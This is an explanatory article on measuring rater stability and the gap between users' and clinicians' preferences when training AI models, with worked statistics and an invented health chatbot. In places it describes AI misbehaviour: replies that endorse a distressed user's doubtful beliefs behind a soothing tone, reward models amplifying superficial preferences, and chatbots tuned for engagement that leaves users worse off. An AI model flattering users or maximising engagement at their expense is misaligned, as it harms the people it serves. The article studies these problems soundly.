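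A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores within a theme vary as much as a random selection of their scores. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half. The researchers simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking the majority verdict on whether each request scored above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6 per cent of requests.

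However, the ratio compares a person's scores for different requests, so it doesn't measure whether they would score the same request the same way again. Li and colleagues also deliberately varied how harmful the requests were. Suppose one rater gives five self-harm requests 95, 100, 100, 90 and 100, and another gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 90. The variances are 16 and 656. If random sets of each person's scores have a variance of 800, the first rater's ratio is 0.02 and the second's is 0.82. The second rater looks far less consistent, but may simply have noticed that some requests were worse than others.

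This could also explain why consistent raters seemed stricter. A person who scores most harmful requests near 100 has little room to vary within a harmful theme, while their low scores for harmless requests keep the random variance high. The same effect appears at the bottom of the scale. One of the three equivalent pairs, about Goldman Sachs executives, was harmless and averaged 6 points in both versions. Only 5 per cent of people scored its two versions more than 30 points apart, compared with 24 per cent for the reactor pair.

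The 18.6 per cent figure may combine the effect of removing inconsistent raters with the effect of removing consistent ones. In the detailed results, 17 of the 150 labels (11.3 per cent) changed when only the more consistent half of the raters served on the panels, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. The sum, 28 out of 150, matches the published figure apart from rounding. Removing a random half would probably change some labels too, since many of the requests were borderline, but the researchers report no such comparison. They also didn't train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one.

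Developers can already account for unreliable ratings by extending the Bradley-Terry model with a separate noise level for each rater or item, to estimate which answers are reliable. But Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a single noise model can't distinguish problems that need different remedies. A person with no opinion provides no useful information, while a person whose opinion depends on wording may give useful answers if the wording stays fixed. They add that the inconsistency leaned towards lenient judgements, a bias that ordinary noise models don't account for.

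The first part of the reply is convincing, because the chatbot's developers couldn't tell from a high noise estimate whether to replace a rater or rewrite a confusing question. The second part is weaker, because it relies on the ratio and because a model could include a term for how strict each rater is. Both approaches work better with repeated ratings, which most datasets lack.

Giving consistent raters more weight would also shift influence from users to clinicians if clinicians repeat their scores more reliably, even if nobody intended that shift. It would also reward a user who always picks the shorter answer, since that rule is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, education and similar traits hardly predicted inconsistency among 97 raters, which is some reassurance that filtering would not exclude one social group. In a health service, it might still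 exclude people whose answers vary because they are frightened or in pain.

### The same kidney decisions over two weeks

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured stability more cleanly by planning the repeated questions. They asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as expected years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of dependents. Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled. Thirty people took part in the first study and 82 in the second, where the six pairs appeared twice per session.

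For each pair of patients, Boerstler and colleagues measured the share of a participant's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. In the second study, this share was at least 99 per cent for three easy pairs and between 86 and 88 per cent for three controversial ones. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59 per cent on average, so these participants were far from random even on the controversial pairs.

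On the most divisive pair, the choices split 53 to 47, yet individuals made their usual choice 86 per cent of the time. Most of the split therefore came from disagreement between people rather than from people changing their minds. Random answers would have produced a similar split but much lower individual stability, so repeated choices are needed to distinguish them from stable disagreement.

The remaining changes don't look like accidental selections. In the second study, participants could go back when a window prompted them to confirm each choice, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. People changed their answers more on pairs that they found difficult and on pairs that took them longer. Statistical models fitted to the same person's answers from different sessions made significantly different predictions, so even this amount of change can affect a trained system.

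Ordinary users may be less steady than these participants. Boerstler and colleagues recruited only people with approval ratings of at least 98 per cent on a survey site, and excluded anyone who completed less than half of the choices. Ten sessions of practice may also have helped people settle on a rule. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes repeated sampling for this purpose, so that a kidney-allocation system learns deeply held views rather than fleeting judgements. The easy pairs suggest that the chatbot's developers could save money by repeating a small random sample of answers to estimate overall stability, and spending the rest of the budget on answers that divide people.

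### Four checks and the sample each needs

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend four ways to test whether a preference holds when something irrelevant changes. The numbers of repeats and reworded items in the table are theirs. The other sample sizes come from standard calculations and give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the 5 per cent significance level. The calculation for rewording assumes scores have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale.

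| Check | What changes | What a mismatch suggests | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the item | Only the time | No settled view, or carelessness | 15 to 20 repeats per person, with at least 20 other items in between |
| Reword it | The wording but not the meaning | A preference that depends on wording | Two versions of 10 to 15% of items, and about 100 people per version to detect a 10-point shift |
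| Swap the order | Which answer comes first | Choice by position | About 800 choices to detect 55% of choices going to one side |
| Ask a related item | The case but not the value at stake | No coherent position, or a poorly matched item | Several items per value, and about 85 people to detect a correlation of 0.3 |

Having professional raters rate some items again is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues describe five people who each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents an item. Repeating 5 per cent of the items adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. But someone who rates only 100 items would see five repeats at that rate, too few to judge whether that person's ratings are stable. A member of the public who presses thumbs up twice a month will never supply enough repeated ratings, so the developers would need to recruit a panel of users for the test.

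Even 20 repeats can identify only very unreliable raters. Suppose the developers keep anyone who gives the same thumbs up or down on at least 15 of 20 repeats. Someone who presses either button at random with equal probability would pass about 2 per cent of the time, but a fairly steady person who repeats 80 per cent of their answers would fail about 20 per cent of the time. The results are better for measuring how stable the whole group is than for ranking its members.

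Rewording a question takes more care because it can change what people are rating. "Is this answer helpful?" and "Does this answer assist the user effectively?" mean roughly the same thing, but "Is this answer accurate and complete?" adds a second criterion to "Is this answer accurate?". The developers can give each version to different people, which requires no extra ratings but needs a large group. Or they can have the same people rate both versions some days apart, which needs fewer people because each person's general strictness cancels out.

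To test whether order affects raters' choices, the developers can randomize the positions of answers A and B from the start and see whether one side wins more often than chance would explain. Eight hundred choices from 800 people are more informative than 800 from 20 people, since a few raters with a strong habit of picking one side could distort the smaller group's results. The developers can also test individuals by showing them the same pair again with the positions swapped. If a rater's choice changes, the cause could be either the passage of time or the new position, so some repeats should keep the original order.

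The related item is the hardest check to interpret because different answers could reflect a sensible exception rather than inconsistency. A user who wants the chatbot to mention serious causes of headache may answer differently about chest pain because she knows that headaches are usually harmless and chest pain often isn't.

### Consistent readings of different questions

A user who always takes "helpful" to mean "calming" would pass all four checks. She would prefer answer A in every session and in either position. She would probably take "useful" to mean "calming" as well, and she would also choose the soothing answer about chest pain. A clinician who takes "helpful" to mean "likely to prevent harm" would choose B just as consistently. The developers would have seemingly reliable evidence that the two disagree about values, even though they might agree if asked separately which answer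 was more calming and which was safer.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks can't detect this problem. They suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understood the criteria and reached their judgements. They also recommend a statistical method called differential item functioning, which looks for questions that two groups answer differently even when their members match on the quality being measured. If users and clinicians agree on every question about reassurance and safety but differ on "helpful", the word is probably the cause. The method needs several questions about the same quality, so it doesn't work on data from a single thumbs-up button. It is often simpler to replace the broad question with narrower ones, as the clinicians did when they split criteria in their rubric.

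### Ratings, rankings, thumbs and behaviour

Each feedback format leaves out something different. Kirk and colleagues chose ratings for PRISM because a score encourages a personal judgement and shows how strongly someone prefers one reply over another. Developers can also turn scores into a ranking later, but not a ranking into scores. Kirk and colleagues accepted that ratings would be noisier and harder to compare between people, since one person's 70 may be another's 50.

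A ranking avoids that problem but forces people to put equally good answers in order. If two greetings are nearly identical, the order may be a non-attitude, given only because the form required one. "No preference" and "neither is acceptable" buttons let people avoid inventing a preference. A thumbs-up button takes less effort and collects feedback while people are using the system for their own purposes, but it doesn't record strength or reasons. The developers could ask for both a choice and separate ratings on a small set of answers. If the choices and ratings often conflict, as the two formats did for Lichtenstein and Slovic, the developers shouldn't rely on either alone to represent what users want.

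Asking people about general principles can also give different results from asking about particular cases. Kirk and colleagues first asked participants how important qualities such as factual accuracy were in an AI system. After each conversation, they asked how much those qualities had mattered in choosing the best reply. The two sets of answers were only weakly correlated. Participants may not have acted on their principles. Another explanation is that the initial answers varied too little to predict much, since nearly everyone said that accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with averages between 86 and 89 out of 100.

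Developers who distrust what users say may prefer to look at what users do, such as how long they stay in a conversation. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* why such behavior can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' welfare. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host refills the bowl, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

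In their model, a user looks at one item after another and has two ways of deciding whether to continue. An impulsive self, which they call system 1, finds each item appealing with probability p, and then the user moves on to the next item automatically. Otherwise a reflective self, system 2, decides. System 2 gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and the chance that it still wants more after any item is q. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. System 2 knows about system 1 and starts a visit only if it expects to benefit overall. For a user who does start, these assumptions imply:

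expected number of items = 1/(1 - q) + p/(1 - p)

expected net benefit = (v - W)/(1 - q) - W × p/(1 - p)

The first part of each line covers the items the reflective self wants, and the second covers those the user views only because the impulsive self keeps going. Suppose each item is one reply from the invented chatbot, with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.75. The user then wants four replies on average. If p is 0.5, she reads five and has a net benefit of 3. If the developers make the replies more enticing and p rises to 0.75, she reads seven, but her benefit falls to 1. At 0.9 she would read 13 and end up worse off by 5, so she stops using the chatbot. Until then, every measure of engagement would have risen, as if she liked the chatbot more and more.

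Longer visits can also mean that users are better off. If q rises because the replies have become more useful, both the number of replies and the benefit increase. Developers can't tell the two cases apart from visit length alone, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest combining behavioural data with even small amounts of other data. The chatbot's developers could ask some users a week later whether the conversation was worth their time.

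The model is theoretical, and it assumes that people's reflective preferences are their true ones. Someone who enjoys a comforting reply isn't necessarily making a mistake. But the distinction between immediate and reflective preferences matters when comparing users with experts. If users give answer A a thumbs up and say a week later that they would rather have had B, their first reactions conflict with their own later judgement as well as with the clinicians' goal.

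### Changing how people answer

A team can try to collect better ratings instead of filtering them afterwards. Any method that changes people's answers may either help them express what they want or change what they want. The difference matters because feedback that repeats the experts' goal can't show where users disagree with it.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices fit the formula that a learning algorithm uses to interpret them. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle on a grid, which lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. Under one formula, people prefer the clip in which the vehicle collects more points. Under another, they prefer the clip in which it makes better decisions, even if the points come later. If the vehicle picks up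 a coin while driving away from the goal, that clip may be the preferred one under the first formula but not the second.

The researchers tried three interventions. Some participants saw the relevant quantity calculated for each clip, others took a training course in one of the formulas, and others answered a reworded question. The first two interventions brought choices close to whichever formula the researchers had selected. Rewording the question helped significantly only for particular formulas in particular settings. When trained participants had to apply a formula in a new domain, their choices fitted neither formula, and the researchers suspect that the task had become too tiring.

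Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed how people expressed their preferences without changing the underlying goals. This is plausible in their experiment, because they had fixed the value of each coin and move. Users of a health chatbot have no such fixed values, so if the company trains them to favor answers that warn about meningitis, nobody can check whether they are expressing their own wishes more clearly or have adopted the clinicians' wishes. It is safer to train users in how to do the task, such as judging the whole answer and not just its first line.

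Telling raters what the system can do is closer to revealing a preference, if the information is accurate. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car then learns to take that road but drives imperfectly, it may go over the edge. The rater wanted a quick and safe journey and was wrong only about how well the car drives. In simulations with artificial raters, training generally worked best when the raters' beliefs about the system's errors were close to the truth.

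Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether such beliefs affect real people's choices. They showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well, a second group a video of it drifting and crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each with a faster and a more cautious version. People who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. After attention and quality checks removed over 40 per cent of the 259 participants, the analysis covered 46 people per group and only the answers in which they were extremely confident. The study is reasonable evidence that beliefs can affect ratings, but it does not reliably show the size of the effect.

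The researchers suggest telling raters about a system's known limits, or regularly showing them its current behaviour. Users of the invented chatbot might value its questions about fever more if they knew that it can't examine them or see their medical records, and they could use that fact to pursue their own aims. But showing them only the chatbot's worst failures would push them towards caution, just as the crash video did.

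IRDA, a system from 2024, uses reflective dialogue, in which a language model discusses examples of an AI system's behaviour with a person and helps them work out what they think of it. This may suit people whose preferences are still forming, but the language model selects which considerations to raise. If a person's answers are steadier after the conversation, they may have reached a settled view, or they may be remembering what the language model emphasised.

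A team can test whether any of these methods steers people by running two versions that lean in opposite directions. If the method helps people find a view they already hold, both groups should reach about the same view. In Dandekar's experiment, the groups reached different views. The invented company could give one group of users an explanation that stresses missed cases of meningitis, another group one that stresses needless trips to hospital, and a third group no explanation. If the first two groups still rate the headache answers differently a week later, part of their preference comes from the explanations, and the developers should compare the third group's ratings with the clinicians'.

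## Measuring where the two groups part

Users' and clinicians' ratings will always differ somewhat, because even two panels of clinicians wouldn't rate every answer alike. The developers first need to check that the difference between the groups exceeds the disagreement within each one. They can then look for the answers, and the features of answers, that divide the two groups.

### Rating the same answers

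Clinicians and users have to rate the same answers on the same form, because a change of format alone can alter ratings. Neither group should see the other's ratings or know which version of the system wrote an answer. At least two people from each group should rate every answer, since agreement within a group can't be measured from a single rating. Everyone should also rate some answers twice.

A company that already has thousands of user ratings doesn't need to collect them again. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, suggest having trusted raters, such as medical experts, rate a random subset of the same items. In the invented case, a random subset of health questions would contain few emergencies, so the developers could add more, provided they report the results for the added emergencies separately from those for ordinary use.

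### From percentages to kappa

Suppose the invented company takes 100 pairs of answers and shows each pair to one randomly chosen clinician and one randomly chosen user. In every pair, A is now the answer from the chatbot's current version and B is the answer from a new one.

| | User chooses A | User chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician chooses A | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| Clinician chooses B | 15 | 20 | 35 |
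| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The clinician and the user disagreed on 40 of the 100 pairs. Most of those disagreements cancel out in the totals, so the groups look similar there, with 65 clinicians and 55 users choosing A.

They agreed on the other 60 pairs, and chance would account for much of that. If the choices were unrelated, both would pick A in 0.65 × 0.55 = 35.75 per cent of pairs and both would pick B in 0.35 × 0.45 = 15.75 per cent, which makes 51.5 per cent. Kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the largest possible amount:

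kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement) = (0.60 - 0.515) / (1 - 0.515) = 0.175

So the clinician and the user got about 18 per cent of the way from chance to full agreement.

Kappa can mislead when nearly all answers deserve the same verdict. Suppose the company asks instead whether each of 100 replies is safe, and the clinician and the user both approve 90, while each rejects five that the other approves. They agree 90 per cent of the time, but chance agreement is 90.5 per cent, so kappa is slightly below zero. Neither figure alone shows that each person rejected only five replies and that they never rejected the same one, so the developers should publish the whole table.

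### Allowing for disagreement within each group

By a common rule of thumb, a kappa below 0.6 is too low to trust. Wong and colleagues argue that fixed thresholds are unreasonable for subjective tasks and varied raters, and that agreement within each group is a better standard of comparison. Suppose two clinicians reach a kappa of 0.50 with each other and two users reach 0.30. A clinician and a user then couldn't be expected to agree perfectly, even if the groups held the same views on average.

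Wong and colleagues start with a cross-kappa, which applies when each group supplies several ratings per item:

cross-kappa = 1 - (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the average difference between every clinician's rating of an item and every user's rating of the same item. The expected disagreement is the average when clinicians' ratings are paired with users' ratings of any item, which leaves only chance agreement. For choices, a mismatch counts as 1 and a match as 0. For numerical scores, the difference is squared. Here each group gives one rating per item, so cross-kappa equals ordinary kappa, which is 0.175.

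They then adapt a correction for measurement error that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(kappa within one group × kappa within the other) = 0.175 / √(0.50 × 0.30) = 0.175 / 0.387 ≈ 0.45

A value of 1 would mean that clinicians and users disagree only as much as the noise within each group would produce, and 0 would mean that the groups agree no more than chance. The estimate of 0.45 implies more disagreement than noise alone would produce, but it is imprecise because it comes from only 100 pairs. The 95 per cent interval around the kappa of 0.175 runs from about -0.02 to 0.37, and the upper end would give a normalised value of 0.96. With 400 pairs in the same proportions, the interval for the normalised value would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.7, before allowing for error in the two within-group kappas.

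Real data show why the correction matters. Wong and colleagues collected four million judgements from raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur about facial expressions in videos.

| Emotion and cities | Agreement within each city | Agreement between cities | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awe: Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Sadness: Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
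| Contentment: Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | -0.03 | -0.06 |

Agreement between cities was very low for both awe and contentment. For awe, raters in the same city hardly agreed either, so most of the disagreement has nothing to do with the city. Only contentment shows the pattern that would worry the chatbot's developers, because raters agreed reasonably well within each city but not between cities.

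When one group is the standard for the other, Wong and colleagues suggest that developers might divide the kappa between the groups by the experts' kappa alone. In the invented case that gives 0.175 / 0.50 = 0.35, so a user agrees with a clinician about a third as well as another clinician would. A team can use this number to decide whether users could do the clinicians' rating. It measures the gap between the groups poorly because it falls whenever users disagree among themselves.

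The correction also treats all disagreement within a group as noise, when some of it is real disagreement. Two of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed about disclaimers too consistently for carelessness to explain it. If the clinicians in the invented example split like that, their kappa will be low and the normalised value will rise, so the groups will look closer than they are. If the repeated ratings reveal such a split, the developers can compare users with each camp of clinicians separately.

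*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) divides the agreement within a group by the agreement between its members and everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that membership makes no difference. The ratio is 0.50 / 0.175, or about 2.9, for the invented clinicians and about 1.7 for the users. To test whether a gap could arise by chance, *GRASP* shuffles the group labels among the raters and recalculates the ratio. Each person's ratings stay together in the shuffle because they aren't independent of one another, as ordinary significance tests would assume, and one person may contribute hundreds. If the developers shuffled the labels 1,000 times and fewer than 50 shuffles produced a ratio as high as the real one, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

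Prabhakaran and colleagues designed the method for demographic groups, such as the 104 raters of different ages and backgrounds who judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. The same shuffling also works for clinicians and users. The ratio stops being meaningful when agreement between groups is near zero or negative, as it was for contentment. A team that tests 20 rubric criteria at the 5 per cent significance level should expect one false positive even if no gap exists, so it needs to correct for the number of tests.

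### Single raters and averages

A coefficient for individual raters can't sensibly be compared with one for averages, which are more reliable. A standard formula, Spearman-Brown, gives the reliability of an average of k raters when a single rater's reliability is r:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k - 1) × r)

Suppose the developers collect scores rather than choices, and for each answer they average the scores of five clinicians and, separately, of ten users. If the kappas of 0.50 and 0.30 serve as single-rater reliabilities, the averages have reliabilities of about 0.83 and 0.81. The two averages would correlate at about 0.37, more than twice the figure for individuals, even though the raters' opinions are the same as before. A developer who divided 0.37 by the single-rater figure of 0.387 would get 0.96 and wrongly conclude that the groups hardly differ. Dividing by √(0.83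 × 0.81), which uses the reliabilities of the averages, gives 0.45 again.

### Endorsement that lay raters missed

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) measured a gap between lay and expert raters in emotional support, where a comforting reply can also endorse a doubtful belief. GPT-5.6 answered about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, with no assigned role, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist.

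Their rubric covers nine behaviours in three categories. Soothing includes comfort and reassurance. Reframing offers another way to see the situation. Endorsing includes agreeing with the user about who is to blame, or stating a guess about someone's motives as fact, as in "They clearly don't respect you." Two other language models scored all the replies. Compared with replies with no assigned role, both the friend and the therapist replies soothed more. The friend replies also endorsed more, by 0.21 standard deviations, and reframed less. The therapist replies endorsed less, by 0.10 standard deviations, and reframed more.

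Two clinically trained raters, recruited through a university's counselling programme, then marked which behaviours appeared in 60 of the replies, without knowing which role had produced each one. In a separate study, 94 American adults each read one post and its three replies, filled in a simplified version of the rubric and rated how helpful each reply was. About three lay raters assessed each reply, and a behaviour counted as detected if most of them marked it.

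| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay majority marked it when both experts had | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Lay majority left it unmarked when both experts had | 59% | 80% | 86% |
| Agreement between the two experts (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Agreement between single lay raters (ICC) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Both experts saw endorsement in 30 instances, and the lay majority detected it in 18 of them (60 per cent, 95 per cent interval 42 to 75). The lay raters found the friend and therapist replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4, with an estimated difference of 0.10 points (90 per cent interval -0.08 to 0.27). Chi and colleagues conclude that evaluation by preference has a blind spot, because a supportive tone can hide a reply's agreement with a user's doubtful interpretation.

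Raters who mark a behaviour readily catch more real instances but also raise more false alarms. In the table, the lay majority's detection rate for soothing was 86 per cent and its false alarm rate was 41 per cent, a difference of 45 points. The difference was 47 points for reframing and 46 for endorsing. This suggests that the lay majority could tell whether a reply contained endorsement about as well as it could for the other behaviours, but needed stronger evidence before marking it. If so, clearer examples of what counts as endorsement might recover many of the 12 missed instances. Individual lay raters agreed much less about endorsement than about the other behaviours, so it may still be harder for one person to judge.

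The expert standard is also weak on endorsement, where it matters most. The two experts' kappa was 0.40, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64, which is compatible with almost no agreement. Counting only the instances that both experts marked removes the disputed cases but leaves just 30. Those instances cover three kinds of endorsement and some may come from the same reply, so the range of 42 to 75 per cent probably understates the uncertainty. Chi and colleagues also deliberately included many replies with high or low endorsement scores, so 60 per cent doesn't estimate how much endorsement people would catch in ordinary use. Their lay raters were reading strangers' posts, and someone in distress might notice more or less endorsement than they did.

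The experts also did not rate helpfulness. They recorded what the replies did, so the study found a gap in detection but did not test whether the experts would have preferred the therapist replies. Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement is sometimes right, such as when someone really has treated the user unfairly. The near-equal helpfulness ratings are also less surprising because the friend and therapist replies differed in endorsement by only about a third of a standard deviation. A more direct test would check whether lay users' helpfulness ratings rise or fall with the amount of endorsement in a reply.

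In Chi and colleagues' results, the average lay score for endorsement agreed with the average expert score at 0.41, and the two experts agreed with each other at 0.40. These figures don't show that lay people match the experts as well as the experts match each other, because the first compares averages and the second compares individuals. Chi and colleagues warn against the same inference about their automatic scorers.

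The invented chatbot's developers should ask about specific behaviours as well as overall approval. If users rate a reply as helpful, the developers still won't know whether it reassured someone without good grounds. To measure whether users and clinicians notice a behaviour, they can ask both groups the same narrow question, such as "Does this reply say the headache is harmless?" They can measure preference separately by asking both groups which reply they prefer.

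### Training a reward model on each group

Coefficients measure the size of a gap but don't locate it. The developers could list the answers on which the groups' average ratings differ most, but with a handful of raters per answer, many of those differences will be accidents. A reward model combines evidence from many similar answers, so a more reliable approach is to train one on the clinicians' choices and another on the users', then test each on both groups. Invented results might look like this:

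| | Correct predictions of clinicians' choices | Correct predictions of users' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on clinicians | 72% | 58% |
| Model trained on users | 57% | 67% |

The developers should compare the numbers within each column, because one group's choices may be harder for any model to predict. Here the clinicians' model scores 15 points higher than the users' model on clinicians' choices and 9 points lower on users' choices, so each model has learned something particular to its own group. If the two models scored the same as each other within each column, the groups would probably reward much the same things.

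This comparison is fair only if both models are trained on the same number of choices about the same answers. A company with 9,000 user choices and 1,000 clinician choices should train the users' model on a random 1,000 of the user choices, or that model may do better simply because it has more data. The test should use questions and people absent from the training data. The developers can then score thousands of new answers with both models and send human raters the pairs that the models rank in opposite orders, so that clinicians spend their limited time on the most likely disagreements.

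### Comparing reward functions directly

It is also possible to compare two reward functions without predicting anyone's choices, but raw scores are a poor guide. Doubling every score or adding ten to it leaves the best behaviour unchanged. So does potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps of a task, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a measure that ignores all three kinds of change, the EPIC distance (short for equivalent-policy invariant comparison). It has two steps, which *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) writes out as follows:

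C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) - R(s, A, S′) - γR(S, A, S′)]

distance = √((1 - ρ)/2)

R is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, and γ is the weight on later rewards. E is the average over randomly drawn actions A and states S and S′. The first line removes the effect of shaping. In the second line, ρ is the correlation between the two reward functions after that correction. The distance is 0 when they match perfectly, about 0.71 when they are unrelated, and 1 when they are exact opposites.

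A chatbot that gives one answer and stops has no later steps, so γ can be 0. The first line then subtracts the average score of all answers to a question from each answer's score. This step is necessary for reward models built on choices, because the zero point of their scores is arbitrary for each question.

Suppose the clinicians' model scores two answers to the headache question at 1 and 3, and two answers to a question about a rash at 11 and 13. The users' model scores the same headache answers at 3 and 1, and the same rash answers at 13 and 11. The models disagree about which answer is better for both questions, yet their raw scores have a correlation of 0.92 because both models score the rash answers higher than the headache answers. If we subtract each model's average score for each question, the correlation is -1 and the distance is 1, the largest possible.

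*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proves that the distance between two reward functions limits how much a system trained perfectly on one can lose when judged by the other. In its experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one also predicted how well trained systems would perform, including in new settings. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the random draws can include situations far from anything in the training data, where a learned reward function gives inaccurate values. The chatbot's developers should therefore average over answers it might plausibly write.

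The developers also need a baseline for the distance. If two models trained on separate halves of the clinicians' ratings are 0.3 apart, a distance of 0.35 between the clinicians' and users' models is little evidence that the two groups differ. A single distance for all questions can also hide opposite rankings of the answers to five emergencies if the models agree on a thousand harmless answers, so the developers should calculate it separately for urgent and routine questions.

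### Altering one feature at a time

Answer A to the headache question is shorter than answer B, sounds calmer and leaves out the warning signs. People who prefer it could be responding to any of these features. To find out which, the developers can make versions of an answer that differ in only one feature.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to produce a plain version. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, because rewriting can also change other things, such as wording or small errors. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

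Clinicians and users could judge the same pairs, each made up of two versions that differ in a trait such as reassurance or length. If users choose the more reassuring version in 70 of 100 pairs and clinicians choose it in 40, the difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 43. If both groups choose the shorter version equally often, length doesn't explain their disagreement.

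Bharadwaj and colleagues' results also give a reason to check any difference between reward models against the choices of real people. Across the altered pairs, the features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices, averaging -0.12, but a positive one with the choices of a strong reward model, averaging 0.36. The reward model's training data helps explain this gap. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer used a list or similar structure, people had chosen that answer 65.5 per cent of the time. A reward model can turn a modest preference like this into a much stronger one. If the users' model favours long answers much more than the clinicians' model does, the users themselves may favour them only a little more, or not at all.

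### Describing preferences automatically

Altering features works only for features that somebody has thought of. To find others, developers can have a language model read the comparisons and propose explanations. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a procedure of this kind for a study of 87 people, who compared replies that used their personal details with replies that didn't. A language model read batches of ten comparisons along with the person's choices, and suggested ten qualities that might explain them. Five batches produced about 50 suggestions, which a further pass merged into around a dozen features, such as relevance to the user's history or unwarranted assumptions about the user. A simple statistical model then learned a weight for each one:

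P(person prefers the first reply) = 1/(1 + exp(-(b + w1x1 + w2x2 + ... + w12x12)))

Each x is the difference between the two replies on one feature, each w is the weight of that feature, and b is a constant. With weights learned this way, the model correctly predicted 72.8 per cent of the clear choices made by people who were not in the training data.

To compare clinicians with users, the developers would take suggested features from both groups' data, settle on one list, and fit the weights separately for each group. A feature with a large positive weight for users and a negative one for clinicians may be a cause of the gap, but the weights alone can't confirm this because features tend to occur together. For example, if reassuring answers are usually short, the model may attribute the effect of reassurance to length. The developers can check by changing only that feature and showing both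 groups the result.

Two other methods serve the same purpose. Inverse Constitutional AI has a language model draft principles and keeps those that best reproduce the recorded choices. *What's In My Human Feedback?* presents a method that uses statistics to find recurring differences between paired answers and then labels them in words.

### When an automatic judge may stand in

Clinicians' time is expensive, so developers often have a language model rate answers in place of people. The model is a fair substitute for a group only if its ratings match the members' ratings about as closely as those match one another. Whether it meets that standard depends heavily on the question.

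Automatic judges do best when they apply a defined criterion on which experts largely agree. Chi and colleagues' two automatic scorers fit this pattern, reaching kappas between 0.63 and 0.72 with the averaged expert scores. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) split empathy into 21 components and found a median kappa of 0.60 between an expert and a language model, and 0.58 between two experts. The models tended to agree with experts on the components where experts agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.67), but this relationship was weak for crowd workers (0.17). *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that, on text-coding tasks from 14 papers, language models agreed with the human coders at an average alpha of 0.33, compared with 0.20 for crowd workers, and did better than the crowd in 11 of the 14. An alpha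 of 0.33 is still low, so a judge that beats crowd workers may not be good enough.

For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists which of two model answers was better overall for 25 questions in their field. A GPT-4 judge agreed with the dietitians 64 per cent of the time and with the psychologists 60 per cent, while the experts agreed with their colleagues 75 and 72 per cent of the time. The judge agreed with lay users 80 per cent of the time in both fields. In explaining their choices, psychologists objected to a reply that offered a probable diagnosis based on vague symptoms, and dietitians flagged false claims about food. The judge often overlooked such harms and tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, which may explain why it agreed less with the experts.

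The difference between lay users and experts may rest on very few questions. All the judge's agreement rates for overall preference are multiples of 4 per cent, as they would be if each group had one combined verdict on each of the 25 questions in a field. The judge would then have agreed with lay users on only four more questions than with dietitians, and five more than with psychologists. Szymanski and colleagues report a highly significant difference (p < 0.0001), which 25 questions per field could not produce on their own. Telling the judge to act as an expert raised its agreement with each group of experts by 4 percentage points, which would be one question. GPT-4 is also an old model, so the exact figures matter less than the kind of mistake it made.

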